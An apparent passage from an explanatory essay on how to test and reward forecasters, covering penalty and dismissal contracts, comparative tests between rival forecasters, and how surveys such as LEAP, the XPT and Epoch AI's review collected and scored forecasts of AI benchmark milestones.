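| 48% | −0.1 | +1 |
| 45% | +0.5 | +1 |
| 40% | +1.5 | +1 |

At 45%, both the bluffer and the expert sign the contract, but only the expert would do research. At 40%, the expert would not do research either, because he expects a higher payoff from naming rain immediately, so the tester would be paying him for his first guess.

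She can turn away bluffers with a wider range of beliefs by raising the penalty and the reward together. If *d* is 200 and *u* is 77, the expert still expects 77 − 75 − 1, or +1, but a bluffer now refuses if he puts the chance of rain between 38.5% and 61.5%.

No penalty can push the lower end of this range below 37.5%. After the study, the expert himself gives a 37.5% chance to the outcome he names, and the contract must still be worth accepting at that belief. It is then also worth accepting for a bluffer who starts with the same belief and has not paid for a study. For the same reason, any contract that attracts an expert also attracts bluffers with certain beliefs. The expert accepts only if he could learn something that would make the terms profitable, and a bluffer who already believes it, with or without good reason, will accept too.

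The tester also needs to know roughly what the study costs. With *u* at 9.5 and *d* at 20, an expert whose study costs 3 expects to lose 1 and refuses. The tester could attract him by raising the stakes, but under any fixed contract, an expert will stay away if his study costs enough.

A bluffer may be able to learn a little too. Suppose he can run a study that identifies the true law 60% of the time. The outcome he names then occurs with probability 45%, so his expected gain is 9.5 − 9 = 0.5 before the cost of the study, and he accepts if the study costs less than that. Lowering the reward to 8.8 would keep him out at even odds and still leave the expert a gain of 0.3. But the tester can only make this adjustment if she knows how accurate a bluffer's study might be.

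### How large a penalty can honest experts bear?

These calculations assume that both forecasters are risk-neutral. Under the original terms, an expert who does everything right has a net gain of 8.5 with probability 5/8 and a net loss of 11.5 with probability 3/8. He gains 1 on average, but if he weighs losses 1.5 times as heavily as gains, the contract is worth about −1.2 to him and he refuses it.

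Higher stakes make this worse. With *d* at 200 and *u* at 77, the expert either gains 76 or loses 124. His average gain is still only 1, so he refuses if he weighs losses even 3% more heavily than gains. The terms that turn away more bluffers therefore also turn away more honest experts. But a bluffer who is certain that the rainy law is true expects to make 27. The people who accept may be the most confident in themselves, which is not what the tester was trying to select for.

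A tester using a scoring rule can deal with risk aversion by paying forecasters in chances of winning a prize. This is less convenient for a penalty, because a forecaster can lose only chances he already has. The tester would first have to give some chances to everyone she approached, and let those who refused the contract keep them.

Forecasters may also be unable to pay the penalty. Suppose a bluffer with an even chance of being right has only 5. Under the original terms, he gains 9.5 if he names the right outcome and loses 5 instead of 10.5 if he names the wrong one. He accepts because his expected gain is 2.25. The tester could ask for a deposit of 10.5, but that would exclude experts who don't have the money.

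A smaller penalty would not solve this if the study is expensive. A bluffer with even odds will refuse the contract only if he could lose more than he could win. If the most he can lose is *L*, the possible gain must be less than *L*. The expert, who pays 1 for his study, then expects less than 5/8 × *L* − 3/8 × *L* − 1, or *L*/4 − 1. He therefore won't accept unless *L* is more than 4, four times the cost of his study.

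The less the study improves the forecast, the larger the stake must be. If a study that cost 1 reduced the chance of the named outcome only from 50% to 49%, the expert would, by the same calculation, have to risk more than 50. So the contract is hardest to use on questions where even good research changes the probabilities only slightly.

### Getting good forecasts without identifying the forecaster

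The tester may care more about making good decisions than about finding out who is informed. Olszewski and Peski, in *The principal-agent approach to testing experts*, look for contracts that give her nearly the best outcome she could hope for with either kind of forecaster. If he is informed, she should do almost as well as if he told her the truth and charged only what his time was worth; if he is uninformed, she should do almost as well as if she had never met him. Sandroni's "do no harm" contract had a similar aim but required the tester to start with a probability of her own, while theirs requires only a default action for each period.

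Suppose that acting on a correct prediction earns her 6, acting on a wrong one costs her 12, and the default action earns nothing. The forecaster could earn 1 per period elsewhere. She offers these terms:

1. The forecaster chooses the length of a *grace period* during which she cannot dismiss him.
2. In each period he gives a forecast, and she takes the action that would be best if it were correct.
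3. After the grace period, she dismisses him for good once her average earnings from his advice fall to 1 or less, since she could then do as well without him.
4. Until then, she pays him 1 per period plus a small share of whatever she earns above that. The share is negative in periods when his advice loses money.

The share gives an informed forecaster a reason to be honest, because he earns most when the person he advises does. The grace period protects him from bad luck. If he predicts correctly 90% of the time, his advice earns her 4.2 per period on average, but without a grace period he would have a 10% chance of losing his job after the first forecast. Over 100 periods, her average earnings would almost never fall as low as 1. He knows the process, so he can work out how long a grace period he needs.

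A bluffer may accept the same terms and also ask for 100 periods. He could cost her up to 1,300 before she dismisses him, but that is only 0.0013 per period over a million periods, and the average approaches zero over an unlimited future. If she never dismisses him, his advice must be worth at least what she pays for it, and it doesn't matter to her whether he understands why it works. She can also save money by hiring a forecaster only in periods when his advice would be worth more than his time.

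Olszewski and Peski show that the forecaster never has to pay the tester anything under these contracts. The threat of dismissal replaces the fine, so it doesn't matter whether the forecaster could afford one. They compare this to meteorologists having to meet a target Brier score. If the tester's gains follow a quadratic rule, she keeps the forecaster as long as his average Brier score meets a set threshold.

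The guarantee requires an infinitely patient tester. If she discounts the future at any fixed rate, Olszewski and Peski prove that no set of contracts can bring her arbitrarily close to the best outcome with both kinds of forecaster. To see why, suppose there is only one period and the forecaster has no other use for his time. If he gets 5% of her gains and bears 5% of her losses, she still loses 11.4 when a prediction is wrong. She can protect herself by making him bear nearly all of the loss, but then he also keeps nearly all of the gain when he is informed.

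A very patient tester who still discounts the future a little can get close to the best outcome if she can dismiss a forecaster and rehire him later. If dismissal is permanent, she may not be able to, as Olszewski and Peski explain with a two-day example. On the first day, the outcome is equally likely to be high or low, and the forecaster knows nothing more. If it is high, he knows the second day will be high too. If it is low, the second day's outcome is again equally likely to be high or low. His advice is therefore useful only on the second day, after a high first day.

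If a forecaster who sits out the first day cannot come back, the employer has to hire him from the start. She must pay him almost nothing after a low first day, because otherwise a bluffer could take the job at her expense. The forecaster therefore leaves after a low first day and earns 1 elsewhere on the second. He could have earned 2 by refusing the job, so she has to offer him about 3 after a high first day. But another expert, who knows that both days will be high, can accept the same contract, give the same forecasts and collect 3 for two days that are worth 2 to him. If she could hire by the day, she would wait for the first day's outcome and pay the first forecaster only when she needed him.

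## Does comparing several forecasters work better than testing one?

Comparing forecasters works better than testing one if at least one of them is informed. An uninformed forecaster tested alone can pass because any lottery Nature uses to choose a probability law is itself a probability law, which he could report. An informed rival knows which law Nature drew, so he can beat that report. *Comparative Testing of Experts* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) uses this difference to explain why the impossibility results for testing a single forecaster no longer hold when a rival is informed.

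Suppose a fair coin toss each day sets the chance of rain at either 10% or 90%. For anyone who can't see the coin, rain has a 50% chance every day. A bluffer who forecasts 50% will probably pass any test that accepts the truth. But an informed rival sees the coin and forecasts 10% or 90%. When the outcome the rival considers more likely occurs, he has given it 1.8 times the probability that the bluffer did. When the other outcome occurs, which is a surprise, he has given it only 0.2 times as much. After 20 days with two surprises, the rival's forecasts have given the whole sequence of weather about 1,570 times the probability that the bluffer's did. The bluffer's forecasts give the sequence a higher probability only if there are six or more surprises in the 20 days, which has a probability of about 1.1%.

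### Picking the likelier of two

For each forecaster, Al-Najjar and Weinstein's tester multiplies the probabilities he gave to what happened, then picks the forecaster with the larger product. This is the same as starting with equal trust in both and updating as the data arrive. If one of them is informed, then very probably either the test picks him or the two forecasts were close on all but a limited number of days. The limit depends on how reliable the tester wants the result to be and what she counts as close, but not on the true probabilities or the other forecaster's strategy.

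A short calculation shows why such a limit exists. Divide the bluffer's product by the informed forecaster's, and take the square root. If the true chance of rain on some day is *p* and the bluffer says *q*, that day multiplies the square root by an average of

√(*pq*) + √((1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)).

This average factor is 1 if *q* equals *p*, and at most 0.995 if they differ by 10 percentage points or more. If they differ by that much on 920 days, the square root averages at most 0.995⁹²⁰, which is just under 0.01. The square root is never negative, so it has less than a 1% chance of reaching 1, the level at which the bluffer ties. Randomizing doesn't help him, because no forecast he might draw makes the average factor greater than 1.

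When the forecasts are close, though, the test may pick the wrong person. Suppose the chance of rain is 90% every day. The informed forecaster says 90% every day, while the bluffer says 50% on the first day and then copies his rival's forecast from the day before. Their forecasts are identical from the second day on, so the ratio between the products never changes. If the first day is dry, which has a 10% chance, the bluffer stays ahead by five to one forever. The tester then credits the wrong person with the knowledge, although she loses little by following him from then on if she only wants good forecasts.

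The test also relies on the informed forecaster reporting what he knows, but a prize for coming first, as in a winner-take-all contest, can tempt him to misreport. Because the test only compares two records, it ranks one forecaster above the other unless they tie, so it will usually pick a winner even if both are bluffing.

### Checking each forecaster on days sorted by everyone's forecasts

Feinberg and Stewart's *Testing Multiple Forecasters* (2008) proposes a test that can reject every forecaster. Each day, every forecaster names a range for the chance of rain, such as 60–70%. The tester then groups the days by the full set of forecasts. One group might contain all the days when the first forecaster said 60–70% and the second said 20–30%. A forecaster passes this *cross-calibration* test if, in every group that keeps growing, the long-run share of rainy days falls within the range he named.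 The share in the example group can't be both 60–70% and 20–30%, so if that group keeps growing, at least one of the two forecasters fails.

This test can catch bluffers that ordinary calibration misses. In the earlier table, where rainy and dry days alternate, the constant forecaster is as well calibrated as the sharp one. A tester who judges them together can use the sharp one's forecasts to separate the rainy days from the dry ones. It rains every day in one group and never in the other, so the constant forecaster fails in both.

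An informed forecaster passes with probability one, whatever the others do. He needs to know only each day's chance of rain when that day comes, not the whole probability law in advance. His rivals' forecasts affect how the tester groups the days, but the rivals make those forecasts before seeing the weather, so they can't fill a group with days on which he was unlucky.

Feinberg and Stewart prove that if one forecaster is informed, any strategy a bluffer uses will fail with probability one under all but a topologically small set of laws. To pass, the bluffer must eventually name the same range as the informed forecaster, or a neighbouring one, every day. This can happen only if there is some finite history after which the bluffer is more likely than not to stay that close forever. There are only countably many finite histories, and for each one, the laws he would stay close to form a nowhere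 dense set, because a law that has matched his forecasts for a million days could still move to the other end of the scale the next day.

As with the tests that use unlimited data, a topologically small set can contain the laws that matter most. Suppose the bluffer always names the range containing the share of past days with rain. He fails under "most" laws, but if each day's rain is like the toss of a coin with a fixed bias, he will learn the bias and pass, whatever it is.

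Cross-calibration can also take a very long time. Feinberg and Stewart show that a bluffer who is certain to fail in the long run will very probably have a visibly worse record than the informed forecaster after some finite time, but they can't give a limit on that time that covers every law and strategy. Adding forecasters divides the record into more, smaller groups. With ten ranges, there are 100 possible groups for two forecasters and 100,000 for five, so a record of a few thousand days would leave most of the 100,000 empty.

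### When everyone is bluffing

Comparing forecasters helps less when all of them are uninformed. An uninformed forecaster who knows how the others choose their forecasts can pass cross-calibration whatever the weather. The others' forecasts then act like rules for choosing which days to check, and an uninformed forecaster tested alone can already pass tests that use such rules. If uninformed forecasters can coordinate their random draws, they can act as a single forecaster and all pass.

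Feinberg and Stewart show that bluffers who randomize independently do worse under a stricter version of the test. The ordinary version counts a frequency of exactly 30% in both the 20–30% and 30–40% ranges, while the strict version counts it only in the higher one. Under the strict version, two forecasters can both pass only if they name the same range on all but finitely many days. Two bluffers who each toss a coin every day to choose between the same two ranges have only about a one in a thousand chance of agreeing ten days in a row.

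Two independent bluffers have a real chance of agreeing forever only if both eventually follow an almost predictable path of forecasts. But a predictable forecaster is calibrated only on a topologically small set of sequences, because the weather can always continue in a way that goes against his forecasts. Outside a small set of sequences, the probability that two or more independent bluffers pass is therefore zero, although one may still pass.

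*Manipulability of Comparative Tests* (Sandroni and Olszewski, 2009) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. According to Barreras and Riascos, the paper shows that two uninformed forecasters can independently pass a comparative test, even if the tester has unlimited data. This result extends earlier theorems about tests that accept the true law, whatever it is.

Feinberg and Stewart's strict test rejects a truthful forecaster under some laws, so the two results are compatible. Suppose the true chance of rain is always slightly below 10% but approaches it so quickly that the long-run share of rainy days is exactly 10%. An informed forecaster correctly says 0–10% every day, but the strict test counts 10% as part of the next range up and rejects him. The ordinary test would pass him, but it also lets two forecasters pass while naming neighbouring ranges, so the argument that independent bluffers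 can't both pass fails.

Like ordinary calibration, the strict test needs forecasts that repeat, so it would not work if forecasters could name exact probabilities instead of ranges.

The tester therefore has to choose between accepting every true law and being able to expose a group of only bluffers. The informed forecasters whom the strict test would reject are rather special cases. A bigger practical problem is that bluffers who know one another can coordinate. Feinberg and Stewart leave open whether she could deter them with incentives.

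### Paying the difference between two scores

Barreras and Riascos adapt Sandroni's "do no harm" contract by replacing the tester's own estimate with a rival's forecast. Each forecaster gets his Brier score minus his rival's, plus a small bonus. By their formula for expected scores, in which higher is better, if the true probabilities are *f*, the forecaster reports *g* and his rival reports *h*, he expects

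‖*f* − *h*‖² − ‖*f* − *g*‖² + bonus.

An informed forecaster who reports *f* makes the second term zero, so he expects at least the bonus, whatever his rival reports. An uninformed forecaster who considers the worst case assumes his rival is informed, which makes the first term zero. He then expects the bonus minus the squared distance between his report and the truth.

Suppose he knows only that the chance of rain tomorrow is either 25% or 75%. His safest report is 50%, which is off by 25 percentage points for rain and another 25 for no rain, so he expects to lose 2 × 0.25² = 0.125 before the bonus. Randomizing protects bluffers against most tests, but here it increases his expected loss. If he tosses a coin to choose between 25% and 75%, he loses nothing half the time and 2 × 0.5² = 0.5 the other half, an average of 0.25. He will therefore refuse the contract if the bonus is below 0.125.

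Barreras and Riascos set the bonus at half the squared distance between the two plausible forecasts, which is 0.25 in this example. This is too high, because a bluffer who said 50% would expect to gain at least 0.125 whatever the truth was and whatever his rival said. The mistake is in the last step of their proof. A report midway between two forecasts is half as far from each of them as they are from each other, so its squared distance from each is a quarter of the squared distance between them, not half. Their argument works if the bonus is less than a quarter of that squared distance.

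With a bonus of 0.1 and a true chance of 75%, the expected payments are:

| Forecaster's report | Rival's report | Forecaster's expected payment |
|---|---|---|
| Informed, 75% | Informed, 75% | 0.100 |
| Informed, 75% | Uninformed, 50% | 0.225 |
| Uninformed, 50% | Informed, 75% | −0.025 |
| Uninformed, 50% | Uninformed, 50% | 0.100 |

The contract needs only one day of weather, but it deters a bluffer only if he thinks his rival is likely enough to be informed. If he expects an uninformed rival to bluff by saying 50%, he accepts the contract unless he thinks there is at least an 80% chance that his rival is informed. Cutting the bonus to 0.01 lowers this threshold to 8%. The tester could then multiply all the payments to keep the contract attractive to experts, but this would also increase the amounts experts could lose on an unlucky day.

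A smaller bonus does not prevent collusion. Two uninformed forecasters who agree to report the same number always get the same score, so each collects the bonus without any risk. Barreras and Riascos acknowledge that their contract always pays uninformed forecasters who submit identical reports.

The tester also needs to know which probabilities the bluffer considers possible to set the bonus. Barreras and Riascos suggest asking each forecaster for two probabilities he finds plausible. But the bluffer in the example could answer 0% and 100%, which would raise the limit on the bonus from 0.125 to 0.5. If she then offered him a bonus of 0.4, he could say 50% and be sure of an expected gain of at least 0.275. She would do better to choose a small bonus without asking.

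Barreras and Riascos also apply the contract to forecasters who are only partly informed. Suppose one forecaster thinks the chance of rain is between 55% and 65%, and another thinks it is between 30% and 70%. If each reports the midpoint of his range, the first expects to lose at most 0.005 before the bonus, and the second at most 0.08. A bonus of 0.04 therefore attracts the first and deters the second.

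However, the contract favors forecasters with narrow ranges, even when those ranges don't contain the truth. Someone wrongly convinced that the chance is between 88% and 92% would accept even more readily than the first forecaster. Barreras and Riascos consider it reasonable to assume that each range contains the truth, but say their result doesn't require this assumption. Without it, the contract may select the more confident forecaster instead of the better informed one.

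### Ranking two forecasters without certifying either

A tester who has to follow somebody's advice may only need to know which of two forecasters is better. Kavaler and Smorodinsky (2017), in *On comparison of expert*, look for a ranking based on an unlimited record, with "inconclusive" as a possible verdict. They want it to have these properties:

- **Anonymous.** The ranking depends on the forecasts and not on who made them.
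- **Error-free.** If one forecaster is informed, the probability of ranking the other above him is zero.
- **Reasonable.** If something happens that one forecaster thought possible and the other had ruled out, the first must have some chance of ranking higher.

They prove that essentially only one test has all these properties. It tracks the ratio of the two forecasters' products and names a winner only if the ratio goes to zero or infinity. In the earlier example where the bluffer copies his rival from the second day, the ratio stays fixed, so the test is inconclusive. That example also shows that Al-Najjar and Weinstein's test is not error-free. Cross-calibration is error-free but not reasonable, because it ignores any group of days that stops growing. A forecaster can therefore rule out something that then happens without being penalized.

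A later paper, *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (Kavaler and Smorodinsky, 2019), gives a version that ranks the forecasters every day. If the first forecaster's product is *F* and the second's is *G*, their ranks are *F*/(*F* + *G*) and *G*/(*F* + *G*). A decision maker could use these ranks as the probabilities in a lottery to decide whose advice to take.

A forecaster can rank high and still be wrong. Kavaler and Smorodinsky give an example in which the true chance of rain is 50%, one forecaster always says 60%, and the other always says 10%. If it rains on five of the first ten days, the product of the probabilities that the first forecaster gave to the actual outcomes is about 135 times the second's. His rank, which is his share of the two products' sum, is then 99.3%. Yet his forecast is wrong every day, and a forecaster who always said 50% would have ranked above him.

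The tester might want a stronger guarantee that an informed forecaster will always rank first in the long run if his law differs from his rival's. Kavaler and Smorodinsky prove that she can have this only if she limits the possible laws to a set in which any two different laws are at total-variation distance 1. Coins with fixed biases form such a set. But even then, no comparison of forecasts can separate the expert from a bluffer who guesses the right bias.

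### When only one person's choice is tried

All these comparisons check both forecasters against the same outcome. This is harder with people who recommend actions, because nobody sees what the rejected action would have led to. In *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals*, Babichenko (2026) studies a government that makes decisions and an opposition that proposes alternatives. One of them knows everything the other knows and more, and each cares only about being judged the better informed.

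If the government and the opposition choose at the same time, the public can identify the better informed side in the long run by adding up points. With two options, the government earns points equal to the value of the result if the opposition recommended the same option, and loses that many if the opposition recommended the other one. The government therefore tries to match the opposition's choice, while the opposition tries to differ.

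This test gives the government a reason to make bad decisions. Suppose everyone knows that one option is worth 9 to the public and the other 1. If the government always chose the better option, the opposition would always recommend the worse one, and the government would lose 9 points each time. In equilibrium, the government chooses the better option only one time in ten, and the public gets 1.8 on average instead of 9. Babichenko proves that with two options, no test that adds up points in this way can both identify the better informed side and guarantee the public more than a coin toss would, which is half of what it could have had.

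If one side sees the other's choice before making its own, no test of this kind can identify the better informed side in general. A test can do so when one option is safe, with a known result, and the opposition speaks before the government decides. But if the government goes first and chooses the safe option, an opposition that knows the risky option was better cannot prove it.

Forecasters avoid this problem if they predict the same event and everyone can see whether it happened. If they instead predict what each of two policies would achieve, the public can check only the forecasts for the policy it adopts.

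## How are forecasts of AI milestones collected, and what do they reward?

Several projects collect forecasts of whether an AI system will reach a stated benchmark score by a stated date. Anyone can check the outcome, so a single milestone can settle the forecasts of hundreds of people. The projects ask forecasters to commit to different things and reward accuracy in different ways, but a forecaster who is wrong rarely loses more than the chance of a prize or some reputation. The projects' published descriptions include no test, announced beforehand, that a forecaster can fail by forecasting badly.

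### A flat fee and a prize for accuracy

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the survey's first three rounds, which drew 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. About once a month, panelists answer five or six questions on subjects such as benchmark scores, investment and jobs. They can revise their answers for a short time before the forecasts become final.

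LEAP pays experts about $167 per survey, superforecasters half as much, and members of the public $8, whatever they predict. These fees attract uninformed people as readily as informed ones. LEAP also awards prizes for accuracy based on proper scoring rules, using the Brier score for probabilities and squared error for single estimates.

For many numerical questions, panelists give three percentiles. The 25th percentile, for example, is the number they think the result has a 25% chance of falling below. The penalty is 0.25 times the distance between this number and the result if the result is higher, and 0.75 times the distance if it is lower. If a panelist gives 60% as the 25th percentile for a benchmark score, the penalty is 2.5 points for a result of 70% and 7.5 points for a result of 50%. Raising the number by one point reduces the penalty by 0.25 if the result is higher and increases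 it by 0.75 if the result is lower. This lowers the expected penalty only while the panelist thinks a lower result has less than a 25% chance, so the best strategy is to report the 25th percentile they believe in.

The prizes could still distort his answers. Murphy and colleagues note that large prizes for top performers can encourage extreme forecasts, as in the contests discussed earlier. They had not yet published in full how scores determine prizes, but they promise that answering a question will never reduce a panelist's chance of winning a prize. Panelists therefore have no reason to leave a question blank, even if they know nothing about it.

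LEAP also gives prizes for the best written explanations and keeps the judging criteria secret to prevent gaming. Murphy and colleagues excluded panelists from the analysis for lack of effort, not for bad forecasts. They removed two experts and 35 members of the public who averaged less than 15 minutes per survey and also wrote explanations averaging fewer than ten words. A bluffer could avoid exclusion by writing slightly longer explanations.

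LEAP does not exclude panelists just for finishing quickly, since some do so after skipping questions on which they have inside information. Because these panelists are honest, LEAP loses answers from some of the people who know most.

The analysts also correct impossible answers. When LEAP asked for the best score on FrontierMath by various dates, a model had already scored 19%, so the analysts raised any lower forecast to 19%. This works a little like an admissible set, except that the forecaster stays in the survey. Such corrections affected fewer than 1% of forecasts.

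The closest thing to a pass/fail test is the selection of forecasters before the survey. Most of the superforecasters qualified by finishing in the top 2% in a year of IARPA's geopolitical forecasting tournament, and the experts qualified through citations, jobs or recommendations. A good record on geopolitics is some evidence of general forecasting skill, but it does not show that someone knows about AI.

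### Shared prizes, rankings and reputations

Most real forecasting contests reward only the highest-ranked entrants, and Witkowski and colleagues say that payments in proportion to a proper score are rare outside experiments. Metaculus sometimes spreads prize money more widely. The human entrants in its seasonal Metaculus Cup shared $5,000 in proportion to their points, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

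Sharing a fixed sum in this way reduces the reward for coming first, but like a lottery with odds in proportion to scores, it rewards forecasters for shifting their forecasts towards the less likely outcome. Suppose two people forecast one event, and each earns points equal to 1 minus their Brier score. One says 90%, and the other believes the probability is 80%. If the second person says 80%, they expect 52.5% of the money. If they say 72%, they expect 52.9%. This incentive should be weaker in a contest with many entrants and questions, because each forecast then has little effect on the total.

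The timing of a forecast can also affect its score. Metaculus' *Comparing Forecasting Track Records for AI Benchmarking* (2024) describes a tournament for AI forecasters with over 300 yes/no questions and $30,000 in prizes. Each question stayed open for 24 hours, and only the final forecast counted. This rule avoids the flaw that Sempere and Lawsen found on Good Judgment Open, where a forecaster's first few weeks got extra weight when a question resolved Yes early.

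In 2021, machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt's group commissioned forecasts of AI progress and offered $5,000 per question. A sum like this can motivate forecasters to study a question carefully, but how the organizers divide it determines whether forecasters also have an incentive to report what they actually believe.

Other forecasters compete only for a place in a ranking. AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked people to predict benchmark scores, risks and revenues for the end of 2025. Epoch AI reviewed the answers of 421 forecasters, most of whom had found the survey through social media or the site's newsletter. The only reward Epoch AI mentions is recognition. Ajeya Cotra, whose 2026 forecasts appeared in the first section, came third.

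Some researchers publish forecasts under their own names without joining a survey. The AI Futures Project, for example, forecasts when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published three months after its forecasting model, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the group moved its dates slightly earlier again.

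A median date commits a forecaster to very little. If Kokotajlo's median is mid-2028, he gives a 50% chance to a later date, so the milestone could arrive in 2032 without refuting him. To score him, a tester would need his full distribution and would have to decide how much weight to give each revision of his forecast. The milestone is also hard to observe, because a company that has both engineers and AI does not have to reveal which it would rather give up.

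### Paying forecasters to predict one another

The Forecasting Research Institute held its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. According to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, it brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts and rewarded both accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. Rewarding persuasion gave participants a reason to explain their reasoning, but it could also reward arguments that were wrong.

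Some questions concerned risks up to 2100, so participants might not live to collect a payment based on the outcome. For distant questions, the tournament used *reciprocal scoring*, which pays forecasters for predicting another group's forecasts. For example, the organizer could charge a forecaster the squared distance between his forecast and the other group's median. He then does best to report what he expects that median to be. If he thinks the others are well informed and trying to find the truth, his best guess about their answer may be close to his best guess about the event.

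Two studies offer some support for this reasoning. In the first, researchers randomly assigned some forecasters to reciprocal scoring and paid others by a proper rule on questions with checkable outcomes. The two groups were equally accurate, and both did better than a control group under neither rule. In the second, highly accurate forecasters predicted one another's estimates of how government policies would affect deaths from COVID-19. They converged on recommendations that, in the researchers' view, still looked sound in hindsight.

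But if everyone shares an error, reciprocal scoring rewards people for repeating it. One XPT question asked when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI systems reached that level in July 2025, an outcome the superforecasters had given only a 2.3% chance. Suppose the organizers had scored forecasts on this question by their squared distance from the superforecasters' figure. A forecaster who believed the chance was 40% would have received a penalty of 0.14 for reporting 40% and none for reporting 2.3%. Under the ordinary Brier rule, which scores forecasts against the outcome, the penalties would have been 0.36 for reporting 40% and 0.95 for reporting 2.3%.

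Reciprocal scoring therefore does little to separate an expert from someone who only knows what experts usually say. It can also reward people who know nothing, if they all expect one another to choose an obvious number such as 50%. Asking forecasters to predict a separate group's answers makes deliberate coordination harder, but both groups may have read the same articles and surveys.

LEAP may use reciprocal scoring in future, although none of its first three surveys did. It already asks some questions whose answers depend on what its panelists will think later. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most LEAP panelists would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. The definition requires a commercial AI system that outperforms very good professionals at nearly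 all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. The future panel will have seen more evidence than today's forecasters, so it may correct an error that they share now. However, forecasters who stay on the panel can help decide the answer to a question they have forecast.

### How accurate have the forecasts been?

By September 2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had known outcomes. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities the two groups assigned to four AI results. The first three are results on benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension.

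| Result | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the experts were less surprised. Like Cotra's five tasks, the four results are not really independent, so the evidence is closer to that from a single question, which would favor the experts by between 2 and 4 to 1. If the results were independent, we could multiply the ratios between the two columns, which would favor the experts by about 65 to 1.

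Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. The direction of their errors varied by question. For example, both groups were too optimistic about green technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50.

Individual experts and superforecasters failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that changed slowly. A bluffer could have used either rule without knowing much about the subjects. The median of the participants' forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but did not clearly beat trend extrapolation.

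The tournament also tested whether accuracy on near-term questions could identify whom to trust about the distant future. Participants' short-term accuracy had almost no correlation with their views of the risks by 2100. A good record may still be evidence of skill, but it did not help decide whether to trust the more worried or the less worried participants.

The survey of 2025 progress had better results on benchmarks. The table shows the median forecasts from Epoch AI's review.

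| Measure | Initial reference value | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

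The jump in FrontierMath was less surprising than it appears in the table. OpenAI's o3 model had already raised the best score to 24%, but the organizers added this result several weeks after the survey opened, so earlier respondents had different information from later ones. The revenue figure was also out of date, because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the three companies' revenue had reached about $6.4 billion by the end of that year, so it still grew almost fivefold in 2025.

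The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the risks from its models. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear threats, and 65% for model autonomy. All three ratings rose. A fourth question had no result because OpenAI removed the category. The three median forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.258, slightly worse than the 0.25 for forecasting 50% each time. Three related questions are far too few to show that the forecasters lacked knowledge.

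People who expected AI to outperform human workers at every task by 2030 did about as well in the survey as those who expected it later. As in the XPT, the results gave little guidance on which long-term view to trust.

The accuracy of a group forecast also depends on who takes part. In early 2025, Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024) had a median forecast of 65.7% from 15 forecasters. They gave even odds that the result would fall between 52% and 78.5%, but the actual score was 40.7%, well below that range. The larger survey's median forecast for the same benchmark and date was almost exactly right.

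LEAP's first results suggest that its experts were too cautious about some benchmarks. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of difficult programming problems, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of problems. The question will therefore resolve at 33% or higher.

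This is a large miss, but the score came from only 15 problems. A reader commented on the report that the four best earlier models had each solved one problem, and three between them. GPT-5.2 solved five. A model that could solve a fifth of such problems on average would get at least five out of 15 right about 16% of the time. The question also asks for the best score by any model, which gives AI companies many chances to get a lucky result. Forecasters should have allowed for this, but the gap between 14% and 33% still partly reflects how the question measures progress.

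In another survey, LEAP asked about the *80% time horizon*, which the AI evaluation organization METR uses to measure the length of tasks an AI system can complete 80% of the time. Task length is the time a human expert would need. When the survey opened on April 20, 2026, the best system had a horizon of 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster predicted 3.5. On May 8, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

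That result was still below both median forecasts, so it does not refute them. But most of the growth they predicted for the year had already happened, with more than seven months left. The survey was open until May 11, so some panelists could have seen the result before they answered. A fair comparison of their accuracy would have to account for when each panelist made their forecast.

Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports that the statistician Nate Silver said on a podcast that AI would take 10–15 years to match top human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected one or two. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the institute found that AI systems had probably caught up with skilled human forecasters on its own benchmark. In September, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup for the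 first time, according to Hindustan Times. Cowen's forecast looks much better so far, although failing to find a difference on one benchmark does not prove that AI systems and skilled humans are equally good at forecasting in general.

### When panelists answer different questions

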